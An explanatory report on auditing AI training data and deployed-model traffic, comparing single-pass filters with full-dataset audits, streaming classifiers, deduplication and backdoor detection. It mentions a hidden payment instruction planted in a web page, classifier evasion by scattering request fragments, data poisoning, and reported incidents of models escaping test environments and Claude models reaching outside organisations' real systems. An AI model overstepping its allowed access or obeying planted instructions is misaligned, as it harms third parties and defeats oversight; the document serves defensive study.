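# Single-pass and full-dataset auditing of AI training data and deployed models

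## What is checked, and what it means to check it in one pass

Companies that build large language models check both the documents they train a model on and the traffic of the finished model for signs of harm. In the training documents, they look for material that would make the model dangerous, including poisoned records, which are examples somebody planted to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. The traffic consists of the requests people send, the model's responses, and the steps the model takes when it acts as an agent, operating software tools by itself to finish a task. There, developers look for people who misuse the model and for agents that do damage nobody asked for.

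A single-pass check reads each record once, in order of arrival, and cannot go back to it. A full-dataset audit can read every stored record, compare records with each other and read them again. Single-pass checks are fast and need little or no storage, which matters to customers with confidential data. Full-dataset audits can find harm that is spread over many records, if somebody kept the records. How much protection a developer loses by relying on a single pass is disputed and depends largely on the type of harm. For example, a single-pass check can recognise a request for a fraudulent email from that record alone, but it may miss a break-in whose steps come from several accounts.

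### What the two bodies of data contain

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies disclose, distinguishes six sources of training data: public datasets, web pages collected by the developer's own software, licensed collections, text written by paid workers, synthetic text generated by models, and usage data from the developer's own products. Training data and traffic can therefore overlap, since a developer may later train on conversations users had with its products.

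The record of a deployed model holds more than a chat transcript. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a typical application into eight stages. The user sends a prompt, and the program around the model looks up which tools are available and passes everything on to the model. The model, which may also draw on outside documents or a stored memory, drafts a plan for using the tools. The program runs them, collects the results and assembles a final prompt. The model then answers, and the program delivers the answer to the user. Harmful text can enter during the middle stages, where a check that reads only the user's prompt would miss it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent summarises a product-review page on which an outsider has hidden an instruction to make a payment.

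### Three choices behind the phrase "one pass"

Reading each record once, storing nothing, and acting immediately are separate choices, but people who call a check "single-pass" often mean all three.

In the theory of algorithms, the number of passes is the number of times an algorithm reads its input. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) considers input that arrives as a stream, such as the packets that reach a network switch. Storing a stream of *m* elements, each with one of *n* possible values, takes about *m* log₂ *n* bits, and the theory concerns what an algorithm can compute in one pass with far less memory than that. A single-pass check may store information as it reads, but *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) notes that it cannot return to an item during the pass unless it explicitly stored that item. *Efficient Algorithms and Data Structures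 for Massive Data Sets* (2010) treats the number of passes and the size of the working memory as two parameters.

Checks differ in how much data they keep, from nothing to everything. A stateless monitor uses only the current request or conversation, while a stateful monitor also uses what it kept from earlier requests. This may be the full text or a sketch, a small summary of a long stream that can be used to answer certain questions about it with a known error. The computation required also varies widely. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for a monitor that groups similar agent transcripts. With *N* earlier transcripts, regrouping all of them at every new request takes work proportional to *N*², and comparing the new transcript with each earlier one takes work proportional to *N*. The paper's own monitor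 compares the new transcript only with the centres of *M* existing groups. For 100,000 transcripts in 1,000 groups, the three methods take roughly ten billion, 100,000 and 1,000 comparisons per request, respectively. The paper's monitor reads each request on arrival and rereads only a few suspicious ones that it has set aside.

A common compromise is to check a sliding window, which covers only the most recent records, by time or number, and drops older ones. *Sliding window order statistics in sublinear space* (2018) cites a proof that no single-pass algorithm can maintain even the largest value in a window unless its memory grows in proportion to the window's size. Suppose a monitor tracks the longest request among the last 1,000, and requests keep getting shorter. Each request will become the longest once the earlier ones drop out, so the monitor has to remember all 1,000 lengths.

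Checks also differ in timing. A check acts before release if it can stop something before it has effects: a response before it reaches the user, an agent's action before it runs, or a training document before a model trained on it goes into use. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes checks on traffic both before and after release. Real-time classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, block dangerous answers as the model produces them. Offline classifiers run later and can be more accurate, because no user is waiting and they can use more computing power.

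A late flag may still be worthless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent that, at message 25 of its record, commits to sending a password-stealing email and, at message 68, mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft, so only flags within the harmful stretch earn credit. Of the 17 monitor set-ups tested, those that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful runs from harmless ones, but all 17 placed their flags poorly when a user had split the harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

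Four familiar kinds of check on live traffic sit at different points on the three scales:

| Check | Readings of each request | What it keeps | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item filter | One | Nothing | Before release |
| Sliding window | One on arrival, more while the request is in the window | The latest stretch of requests | Before or after release |
| Nightly batch job | One or more, alongside the rest of the day's requests | The day's requests, until the job ends | After release, within a day |
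| Retrospective investigation | As many as the investigators want | Everything still in storage | After release, often by months |

Item filters are the most widespread; according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models. The two middle rows can describe a single system, one that keeps a sliding window of data but checks it in batch jobs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service for business customers in which automated systems analyse a "rolling window" of traffic. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the software does this in occasional 15-minute scans of stored data.

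### Who can read the data again

A training set usually stays in storage, so its developer can check it again later, when someone thinks of a new harm to look for, though each pass means paying for the computing again. Even a slow audit of the whole set can finish before release, and so before any document in it can do harm through the model. A full audit of a month's traffic to a deployed model can finish only after that month's responses have been sent.

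Newer training methods make this distinction slightly less clear. Wan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as drawing attention away from training on web text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its training material as it trains, and that material is also lost unless the developer saves it.

Outsiders mostly cannot read training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that only IBM, of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, gives external parties such as auditors access to its training data. Outside auditors of the other twelve therefore cannot make even one pass over the data. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about, in a year when the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100.

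Deployment data is lost unless someone decides to keep it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days by default. Eligible customers can instead obtain zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

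Organisations must decide which records to keep before they know what an audit will find in them. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, about one in 23,500, a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. The reviewers identified all the incidents within a day of starting. The earliest dated from April, so its record would have been gone if Anthropic had kept runs for only 30 days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

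### Where a harm shows

Some harms are visible in a single record, such as a request for a fraudulent email or the review page with the hidden payment order. Any check that reads the record has a chance to catch the harm, and a second reading adds little beyond another judgment of the same content.

Other harms are visible only through repetition. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with masses of fake clicks. One click isn't enough to tell which, but ten thousand would be almost conclusive evidence of a click farm. In a training set, the equivalent is a planted phrase that appears in hundreds of otherwise unrelated documents.

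A harm can also lie in a combination of dissimilar records. Brown and colleagues recount a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers targeted thirty organisations by splitting the work into small tasks that looked defensive, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. This is distributed misuse, in which a harmful task is split across several conversations or accounts so that no single one reveals it. Detecting combinations takes more memory than detecting repetition. A check can detect repeats by storing only a short fingerprint of each text and a count, but to link two different requests it must have stored the parts of their content that connect them.

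The remaining harms show up only in statistics over the whole set of records. Zhang and colleagues mention a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool, all from a single region, in an application that learns from its users' feedback. Each rating looks ordinary by itself. Requests made with a stolen access key also look ordinary one at a time and stand out only against the account's behaviour over time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

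### Eight requests from three accounts

An invented log makes the differences concrete. Dunmore is a company, and one attacker controls both account A and account B.

| No. | Time | Account | Request | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | A | List the machines on the Dunmore office network | Harmful: break-in, first step |
| 2 | 09:04 | B | Translate this letter to my landlord | Harmless |
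| 3 | 09:10 | C | Write a first-time guest's five-star review of the Harbour Café | Harmful: fake review |
| 4 | 09:15 | C | Write an email that poses as a bank and asks for a password | Harmful: fraud |
| 5 | 09:21 | A | Explain how criminals fake emails from banks | Harmless |
| 6 | 09:30 | C | Write a first-time guest's five-star review of the Harbour Café | Harmful: fake review |
| 7 | 09:38 | B | Check which of these Dunmore passwords still work | Harmful: break-in, second step |
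| 8 | 09:45 | C | Correct the spelling in this menu | Harmless |

An item filter can catch the bank email in request 4, but it misses the identical reviews in requests 3 and 6 because neither is suspicious on its own. A sliding window of three requests also misses the repetition, because when request 6 arrives the window holds only requests 4, 5 and 6. A window of four requests would catch it, as would a stateful monitor that keeps a fingerprint of every request from each account.

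The break-in is harder to detect. Network administrators send requests like 1 and 7 every day, so a monitor that keeps a separate history for each account finds nothing odd in A or B. A check needs both requests and also linkage, which is evidence that separate requests or accounts belong to the same actor. Here the evidence is the name Dunmore, and it is weak, since two honest employees might have sent the same pair. A nightly full-dataset audit can compare all 28 pairs of requests and find the name. A single-pass check could also have found it if its designer had decided in advance to record every company that a request mentions, whereas an auditor with the stored log can decide to look for company names afterwards.

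One statistic of the whole log is whether any single account sends more than half of all requests, which might point to a stolen key. A well-known single-pass method for finding such an account stores only one name and one counter. When the counter is zero, the method stores the name of the next account to appear and sets the counter to one. Otherwise, it adds one if the next request comes from the named account and subtracts one if it comes from a different account. If some account has a majority, its name is the one stored at the end. On this log the method ends with C and a counter of 2, although C sent only four of the eight requests, which is not a majority. The sequence C, C, C, C, C, A, B, A ends with the same name and counter, but there C does have a majority. A second pass that counts C's requests can distinguish the two cases. With three accounts, a provider could avoid the second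 pass by keeping a counter for each, but with millions of accounts this takes a lot of memory. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* states that no single-pass method with small memory can decide in general whether a majority exists.

The same log can illustrate the usual measures. Suppose the item filter correctly flags request 4 but wrongly flags request 5 because of its vocabulary. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches, which is one of five, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is one of three, or 33%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which is one of two, or 50%. If the nightly audit flags all five harmful requests and also request 5, its recall is 100%, its precision is 83%, and its false positive rate is still 33%.

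These figures depend on what one counts. With the fingerprints added, the item filter also flags request 6, though the matching request 3 had already gone out. It then catches two of the five harmful requests, a recall of 40%. If the fraud, the fake reviews and the break-in count as one case each, it catches two of three, or 67%. Brown and colleagues also count by case. They treat a campaign as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and they measure false positives as a share of harmless conversations. The log also has a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic, and precision drops as harm becomes rarer even if the check stays the same. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a false positive rate held below 10%, and avoid a popular combined score that shifts with the share of harmful cases.

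Unlike the three measures, detection delay includes time. It is the number of records, or the amount of time, between the start of a harm and the alarm. The item filter's delay for the bank email is zero. The fingerprints raise an alarm about the fake reviews after three records, or twenty minutes. If the nightly audit runs at midnight, it reports the break-in fifteen hours after request 1 and more than fourteen hours after the attacker asked which passwords still work.

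## The view that checking each item as it arrives is enough

The case for item-by-item checks starts with speed. In the invented log, the item filter flagged the fraudulent bank email before anyone received it, while a midnight audit would have reported it more than fourteen hours later. If a model gives someone instructions for making a weapon, the developer gains little from finding out the next morning.

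Item checks also take little compute and are easy to run at scale. The compute they need grows only in proportion to the data, whereas comparing every pair of documents in a training set of 500 million would take more than 10¹⁷ comparisons, though auditors have shortcuts. Each check is independent of the others, so a developer can divide a training set among a thousand machines, or run a classifier alongside a model while it answers. The developer can also discard each record after checking it, so item checks can be used for customers with zero data retention.

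Few researchers claim that checking each item as it arrives is enough on its own. The papers with the best evidence for these checks mostly recommend them as one safeguard among several. But their results are good enough that anyone who wants to store and search more data should have to show why it is needed.

### Filtering a training set one document at a time

A filter for a large training set must use very little compute on the average document and can examine only the doubtful ones carefully. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to produce a language model that contains little knowledge of biological weapons but is otherwise normal. They used published research on related topics, such as the genetics of viruses, as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

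The first stage screens documents with a list of keywords. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, then checked that each term was relevant. The researchers dropped terms common in ordinary biology, keeping a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the unwanted papers. This left 6,178 terms. A document that contains fewer than two of them goes straight into the training set. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this way, with only a text search on ordinary processors.

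The remaining 8% go to a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It can read 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it reads longer documents in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. A news report that mentions "coronaviruses" and an "inactivated vaccine" would reach this stage and might still pass. The researchers preferred losing some good text to letting bad text through, so they set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the filter removes many documents the classifier rates as probably harmless.

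On a varied set of test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted, so the classifier has to check what the list flags.

Building and running both stages took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed for one training run. The share of machine time was larger perhaps because the chips were partly idle while ordinary processors searched for keywords. It is still modest, and the developer can train several models on the same filtered data.

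### What the filter does to the model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on a public set of biology questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores 25%. In a second version, they hid the choices from the model and recorded which answer it rated most probable. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

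| Filter | Unwanted biology, choices shown | Unwanted biology, choices hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the choices were hidden and somewhat better when they were shown. That improvement may partly reflect general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The general scores barely changed, and because there was only one model per filter, differences of a point or two may be noise.

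Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot check the traffic of a model running on somebody else's computer, so any protection must be built into the model. An attacker can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on the relevant texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards, added after training, could resist.

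Ten thousand steps is not expensive, though. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable texts could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. The texts may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the benchmark they used and its document collections cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

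Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models that read protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins, with a bigger drop in larger models, but stayed about as good on all other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the ability and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

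A filter can also work on smaller units than documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) blanked out individual tokens to remove medical knowledge, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Training on unfiltered data could match the medical performance of their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, using about 1/30 of the computing when they filtered documents and less than 1/7,000 when they filtered tokens. The token filter also did less damage to biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. But when they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing a token compensates for a poor classifier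 but removes more harmless text.

Common practice has so far not matched results like these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters that removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from a new language model's training data. The developers left harm-specific detection for future versions.

### Matching images against a list

Developers can check for known images of child sexual abuse with almost no judgement. Child-safety organisations and companies keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of images that people have already identified as abuse. Software computes the hash of each new image and looks it up in the list. Developers need only the hashes, so they don't have to keep copies of the images, which are a crime to possess.

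An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers who build on its models recommends perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter than its neighbour. Two pictures match if their strings of digits differ in only a few places.

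OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company compares images with hashes from its own child-safety team and from the library of Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-protection technology. Hash matching can find only known abuse images, so OpenAI also runs a Thorn classifier on uploads to find new ones. The company says it also removes child sexual abuse material from its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities.

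Hash matching is probably the best example for the item-by-item view, because the harm is complete in one file.

### Scoring a response while the model writes it

In deployment, a classifier that reads the model's responses does the job of a document filter. If it waits for the complete response, either the user may read harmful text before the classifier flags it, or every user has to wait. Developers therefore want a classifier that judges a response as the model generates it, which is harder because most harmful responses begin harmlessly.

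*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary classifier does much worse when it has to judge responses before they are complete. The study measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones, where F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses scored 0.93 on complete responses. When it had to give a verdict after every token, its score fell to 0.79 because it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless responses.

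Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, was trained on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label on every word. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a simple rule then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful. In use, the monitor scores each token and stops the response once it has counted a set number of harmful ones. Raising that number reduced false alarms but increased misses, with precision rising from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falling from 0.99 to 0.91.

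At the best settings, the monitor reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after reading 18% of the response on average. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first tenth of the text. Checking a token took slightly less time than generating the next one, so the monitor ran one token behind the model and hardly slowed it down. However, a monitor as large as the model would roughly double the computing power needed.

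The scores come from a test set in which 44% of the responses were harmful. The largest version of the monitor still flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones, and a commercial service could hardly refuse that many ordinary requests. But many of the harmless responses in the test answered harmful prompts, so the rate on everyday traffic might be lower.

The best published figures for real traffic come from Anthropic. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for prompts and another for responses as the model wrote them. Both learned from examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to use commercially.

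Its successor had to use less compute and be harder to fool. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the older design by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a long, innocent prompt, or by having the model answer in a disguised form that made sense only together with the prompt. The first remedy was a single classifier that read the response together with the conversation that led to it. This was more robust but used 50% more compute than the older design.

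The savings came from the same idea as in *Deep Ignorance*, a first stage that uses little compute and passes on only doubtful cases. Here the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies numbers the model has already computed internally for each token by learned weights and adds up the results. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

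One suspicious token should not stop a response, so the probe uses a running average of token scores. If *z* is the newest token's score and *s* is the average so far, the new average is (1 − *a*)*s* + *az*, where *a* is a small fixed fraction. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and every token so far has scored 0. One token with a score of 10 raises the average only to 1, while ten such tokens in a row raise it to 6.5. The probe only has to store one number between tokens. When the average passes a threshold, a larger classifier evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

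Anthropic's training examples had one label for each whole exchange, so two responses with the same harmless opening could carry opposite labels. This would train the probe to give the opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Li and colleagues had solved this problem by labeling individual words. The Anthropic researchers instead gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe rated most likely to be harmful. The probe could then rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty.

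Paid testers tried to break four versions of the system, looking for a method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
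| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The last version escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and refused one query in 2,000. If the older design still added 23% to the cost of running the model, this one would add less than 1%. The robustness figures are less certain because the last three rows are based on two, five and one discovered weaknesses, so their order could be due to chance. The refusal rate covers only one family of harms, so a developer who added classifiers for fraud or hacking would refuse more queries.

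### When the filter improves

A single-pass check can use only what is known when it runs. If a developer later improves the filter, documents that passed the old version stay in the training set unless somebody checks them again. Hash lists have the same problem, since an image can enter a dataset before anyone adds it to a list. Auditors found known abuse images in the public dataset LAION-5B after its release.

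The usual reply is to treat filters like software. The developer numbers each version, records which version passed each document and with what score, and rescans when the filter changes. The figures from *Deep Ignorance* suggest what this would cost:

- **New threshold.** The developer only has to compare the stored scores with the new value. In the final training stage, which drew on about 89 million documents, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2% and one of 0.0105 removed 5%, so a change from the first to the second would remove another 2.6 million documents. One score for each of the roughly 500 million documents in the whole project would fit in two gigabytes.
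- **New classifier for the same harm.** The classifier has to reread only the documents that the keyword list flags. This reading took about 0.25% of the computing for one training run.
- **New kind of harm.** The developer needs new keywords, new labelled examples and a new classifier, and so pays something like the full 0.83%. About 70% of that sum went into preparing the filter.

Rescanning a training set is therefore practical, and it largely answers the objection for a developer who reuses the same documents in the next model. It doesn't help the current model, which has already learned from documents that a better filter would have removed. The developer can retrain from the start, which takes more than a hundred times as much computation as the filter, or try to remove the knowledge from the finished model. Removal works less well. Rathi and Radford compared their token filter with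 a leading removal method on their largest model and found that an attacker needed one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning text to undo the removal as to undo the filtering. If the developer has already released the weights, neither option changes the copies that other people hold.

The reply is weaker still for live traffic. An improved classifier protects users from the day it is deployed, and *Constitutional Classifiers* presents the written list of rules as a way to update the system quickly when new threats appear. But the provider can find out what the old classifier missed only if it gives up the advantage of storing no user data. Defenders of the view can argue that a late discovery would not have prevented the harm. This is true of a weapon recipe already sent, but less so when the user is still active and the provider could close the account.

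### Harm that no single record contains

A better item filter doesn't help if each record is harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with a small version of this problem by having their classifier judge the prompt and the response together. Developers can extend the record to a whole conversation without storing anything extra, because the model already needs the conversation to answer. But an item check will still miss misuse distributed across many conversations. Its defenders have to concede this, and can argue only that the check makes the attacker's work slower and more expensive.

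Even hash matching is not enough by itself. OpenAI says that some people it has banned for child-abuse offences return under new accounts, and that an investigations team looks for them. Hash matching can identify a known image that they upload, but it cannot show that OpenAI has banned the uploader before.

Defenders concede more on training data, because a model can learn things that no single document teaches outright. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. They accept that a classifier for medical content may pass text that doesn't look medical but still improves a model's medical ability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) make the same point about filters in general, which estimate what a document will teach but do not measure what the model learns.

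Their remedy is to act on the model during training. They removed medical documents from the training data, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At about one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The filter supplied the documents for the extra steps but accounted for only a small part of the resistance.

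Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, while tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests do not depend on precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. People who insert poisoned records aim to plant a very narrow behaviour.

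Some developers already go beyond item-by-item checks when preparing their data, though for other reasons. Beam's developers removed near-duplicate passages so that the model would not memorise them. Finding these duplicates requires comparing passages with each other.

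## The view that the whole training set must be examined

The case for full-dataset audits is that some properties of a training set lie in how its documents relate to each other, so an auditor can read each document carefully and still miss them. Duplication is one such property, because a passage is a duplicate only if another copy appears elsewhere in the set.

A record's effect on the model can also depend on the other records in the training set. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, trained image classifiers on random parts of a poisoned dataset and tracked one wrong answer that the poison caused. The wrong answer persisted when they left out up to half of the data at random. Each planted image had almost no effect on its own, because the others still caused the error. An auditor who removed one suspicious image and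 retrained the model would therefore see no change, even if the image was poisoned.

### Finding near-duplicates

A program can easily find exact copies by keeping a hash of every document, or a Bloom filter, a compact record of the hashes that have appeared so far. But copies on the web often differ in a date or a name, which makes their ordinary hashes completely different. MinHash, a method from 1997, gives similar documents similar fingerprints.

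Review A reads "the café serves good coffee and cake", and review B reads "the café serves good coffee and tea". MinHash splits each review into overlapping word pairs. The reviews contain seven different pairs, five of which occur in both, so their similarity is 5/7, or 0.71. Four hash functions then each give every pair an arbitrary number, and for each review MinHash keeps only the smallest number from each function.

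| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the café | A and B | 52 | 63 | 38 | 81 |
| café serves | A and B | 17 | 29 | 94 | 46 |
| serves good | A and B | 88 | 41 | 20 | 59 |
| good coffee | A and B | 34 | 77 | 66 | 25 |
| coffee and | A and B | 71 | 90 | 51 | 33 |
| and cake | A | 60 | 12 | 73 | 70 |
| and tea | B | 45 | 55 | 84 | 92 |
| **Signature of A** | | 17 | 12 | 20 | 25 |
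| **Signature of B** | | 17 | 29 | 20 | 25 |

The signatures agree in three of four places, or 0.75, which is close to 0.71. For any one hash function, they agree exactly when the smallest of all seven numbers belongs to a shared pair, which has a 5/7 chance of happening. A longer signature gives a better estimate, and a signature of a given length takes the same space for a review as for a novel.

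Comparing every signature with every other would still be far too slow for a large training set, so the usual shortcut is banding. The program cuts each signature into bands and indexes the document under the contents of each band. Two documents match if at least one band is identical in both. With two bands of two numbers each, the reviews differ in the first band (17, 12 against 17, 29) but agree in the second (20, 25), so the program finds them. With 14 bands per document, 500 million documents produce 7 billion index entries, which is manageable.

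If two documents have similarity *s*, they agree on a band of *r* numbers with probability *sʳ*, and on at least one of *b* bands with probability 1 − (1 − *sʳ*)*ᵇ*. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 numbers, computed from five-word sequences. This finds 56% of document pairs with a similarity of 0.7, 92% of those at 0.8 and 98.8% of those at 0.85. At 0.5 it finds only about 5%, so it would miss most planted texts that someone has reworded heavily. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes using 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112, which gives a sharper cut-off but takes about 80 times as much hashing.

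A program can do all of this in one reading by computing each document's signature as it arrives and looking it up among the earlier ones. But it must keep something from every document, and the size of a group of copies is known only at the end. That size often matters, since two copies of a press release are ordinary, but four hundred unrelated pages that share one odd paragraph are worth examining.

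### Comparing across the whole set or within its parts

FineWeb is a public training set of 15 trillion tokens, drawn from 96 web snapshots taken by Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all the snapshots would give the best data. After basic filtering, they had about 36 trillion tokens. They started with the newest snapshot and worked back, removing from each one whatever matched those already processed. This left 4 trillion tokens, and the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text.

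Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot, one on the text they had kept and the other on the text they had removed, which they first deduplicated within itself. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, perhaps because people copy good pages more often than bad ones. Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced much better models. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small groups does harm.

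These experiments measured how well models answered general questions, not how safe they were. They mainly give auditors a reason to separate finding copies from deleting them. A planted page that stayed online for years could survive once in every snapshot, and so appear up to 96 times in a deduplicated dataset. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor, compares documents across all snapshots in each language and uses the number of copies to decide how often a text should appear in training. A safety audit could use the same counts.

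Reading a sample is a poor substitute for examining the whole training set. Penedo and colleagues simulated a set of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document looked unique. Even in a sample of 100 billion tokens, each document had an average of only about 0.5 other copies. The problem is worse when a harm consists of two matching documents, because a 1% sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing both.

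### Records that stand out inside the model

Even when poisoned records don't look alike as text or images, they may resemble each other in the numbers a model computes when it processes them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To one class they added 250 or 500 images that carried a small mark and a wrong label. The trained model classified ordinary images as well as a clean model did, so the usual tests did not reveal the backdoor.

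Their method has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For every record in one class, write down the model's internal representation, a list of *d* numbers from one of its later layers.
3. Compute the mean of these lists and subtract it from each.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each record by its distance from the mean along that direction, squared.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned records expected. After doing this for every class, retrain from scratch.

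In a small example with *d* = 2, four clean records have the representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned one has (5, 5). The mean is (1, 1), and the direction of greatest variance is the diagonal. The clean records score 0.5, 4.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and the poisoned one scores 32.

In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues tried eight combinations of mark and class. With 250 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in four cases and left 57 in the worst case. With 500, it never left more than 7. Before cleaning, the models put between 74% and 99.9% of marked images in the attacker's chosen class. After retraining, the figure was within one percentage point of that for a model trained without the poisoned images. The method failed on raw pixels because ordinary pictures vary too much.

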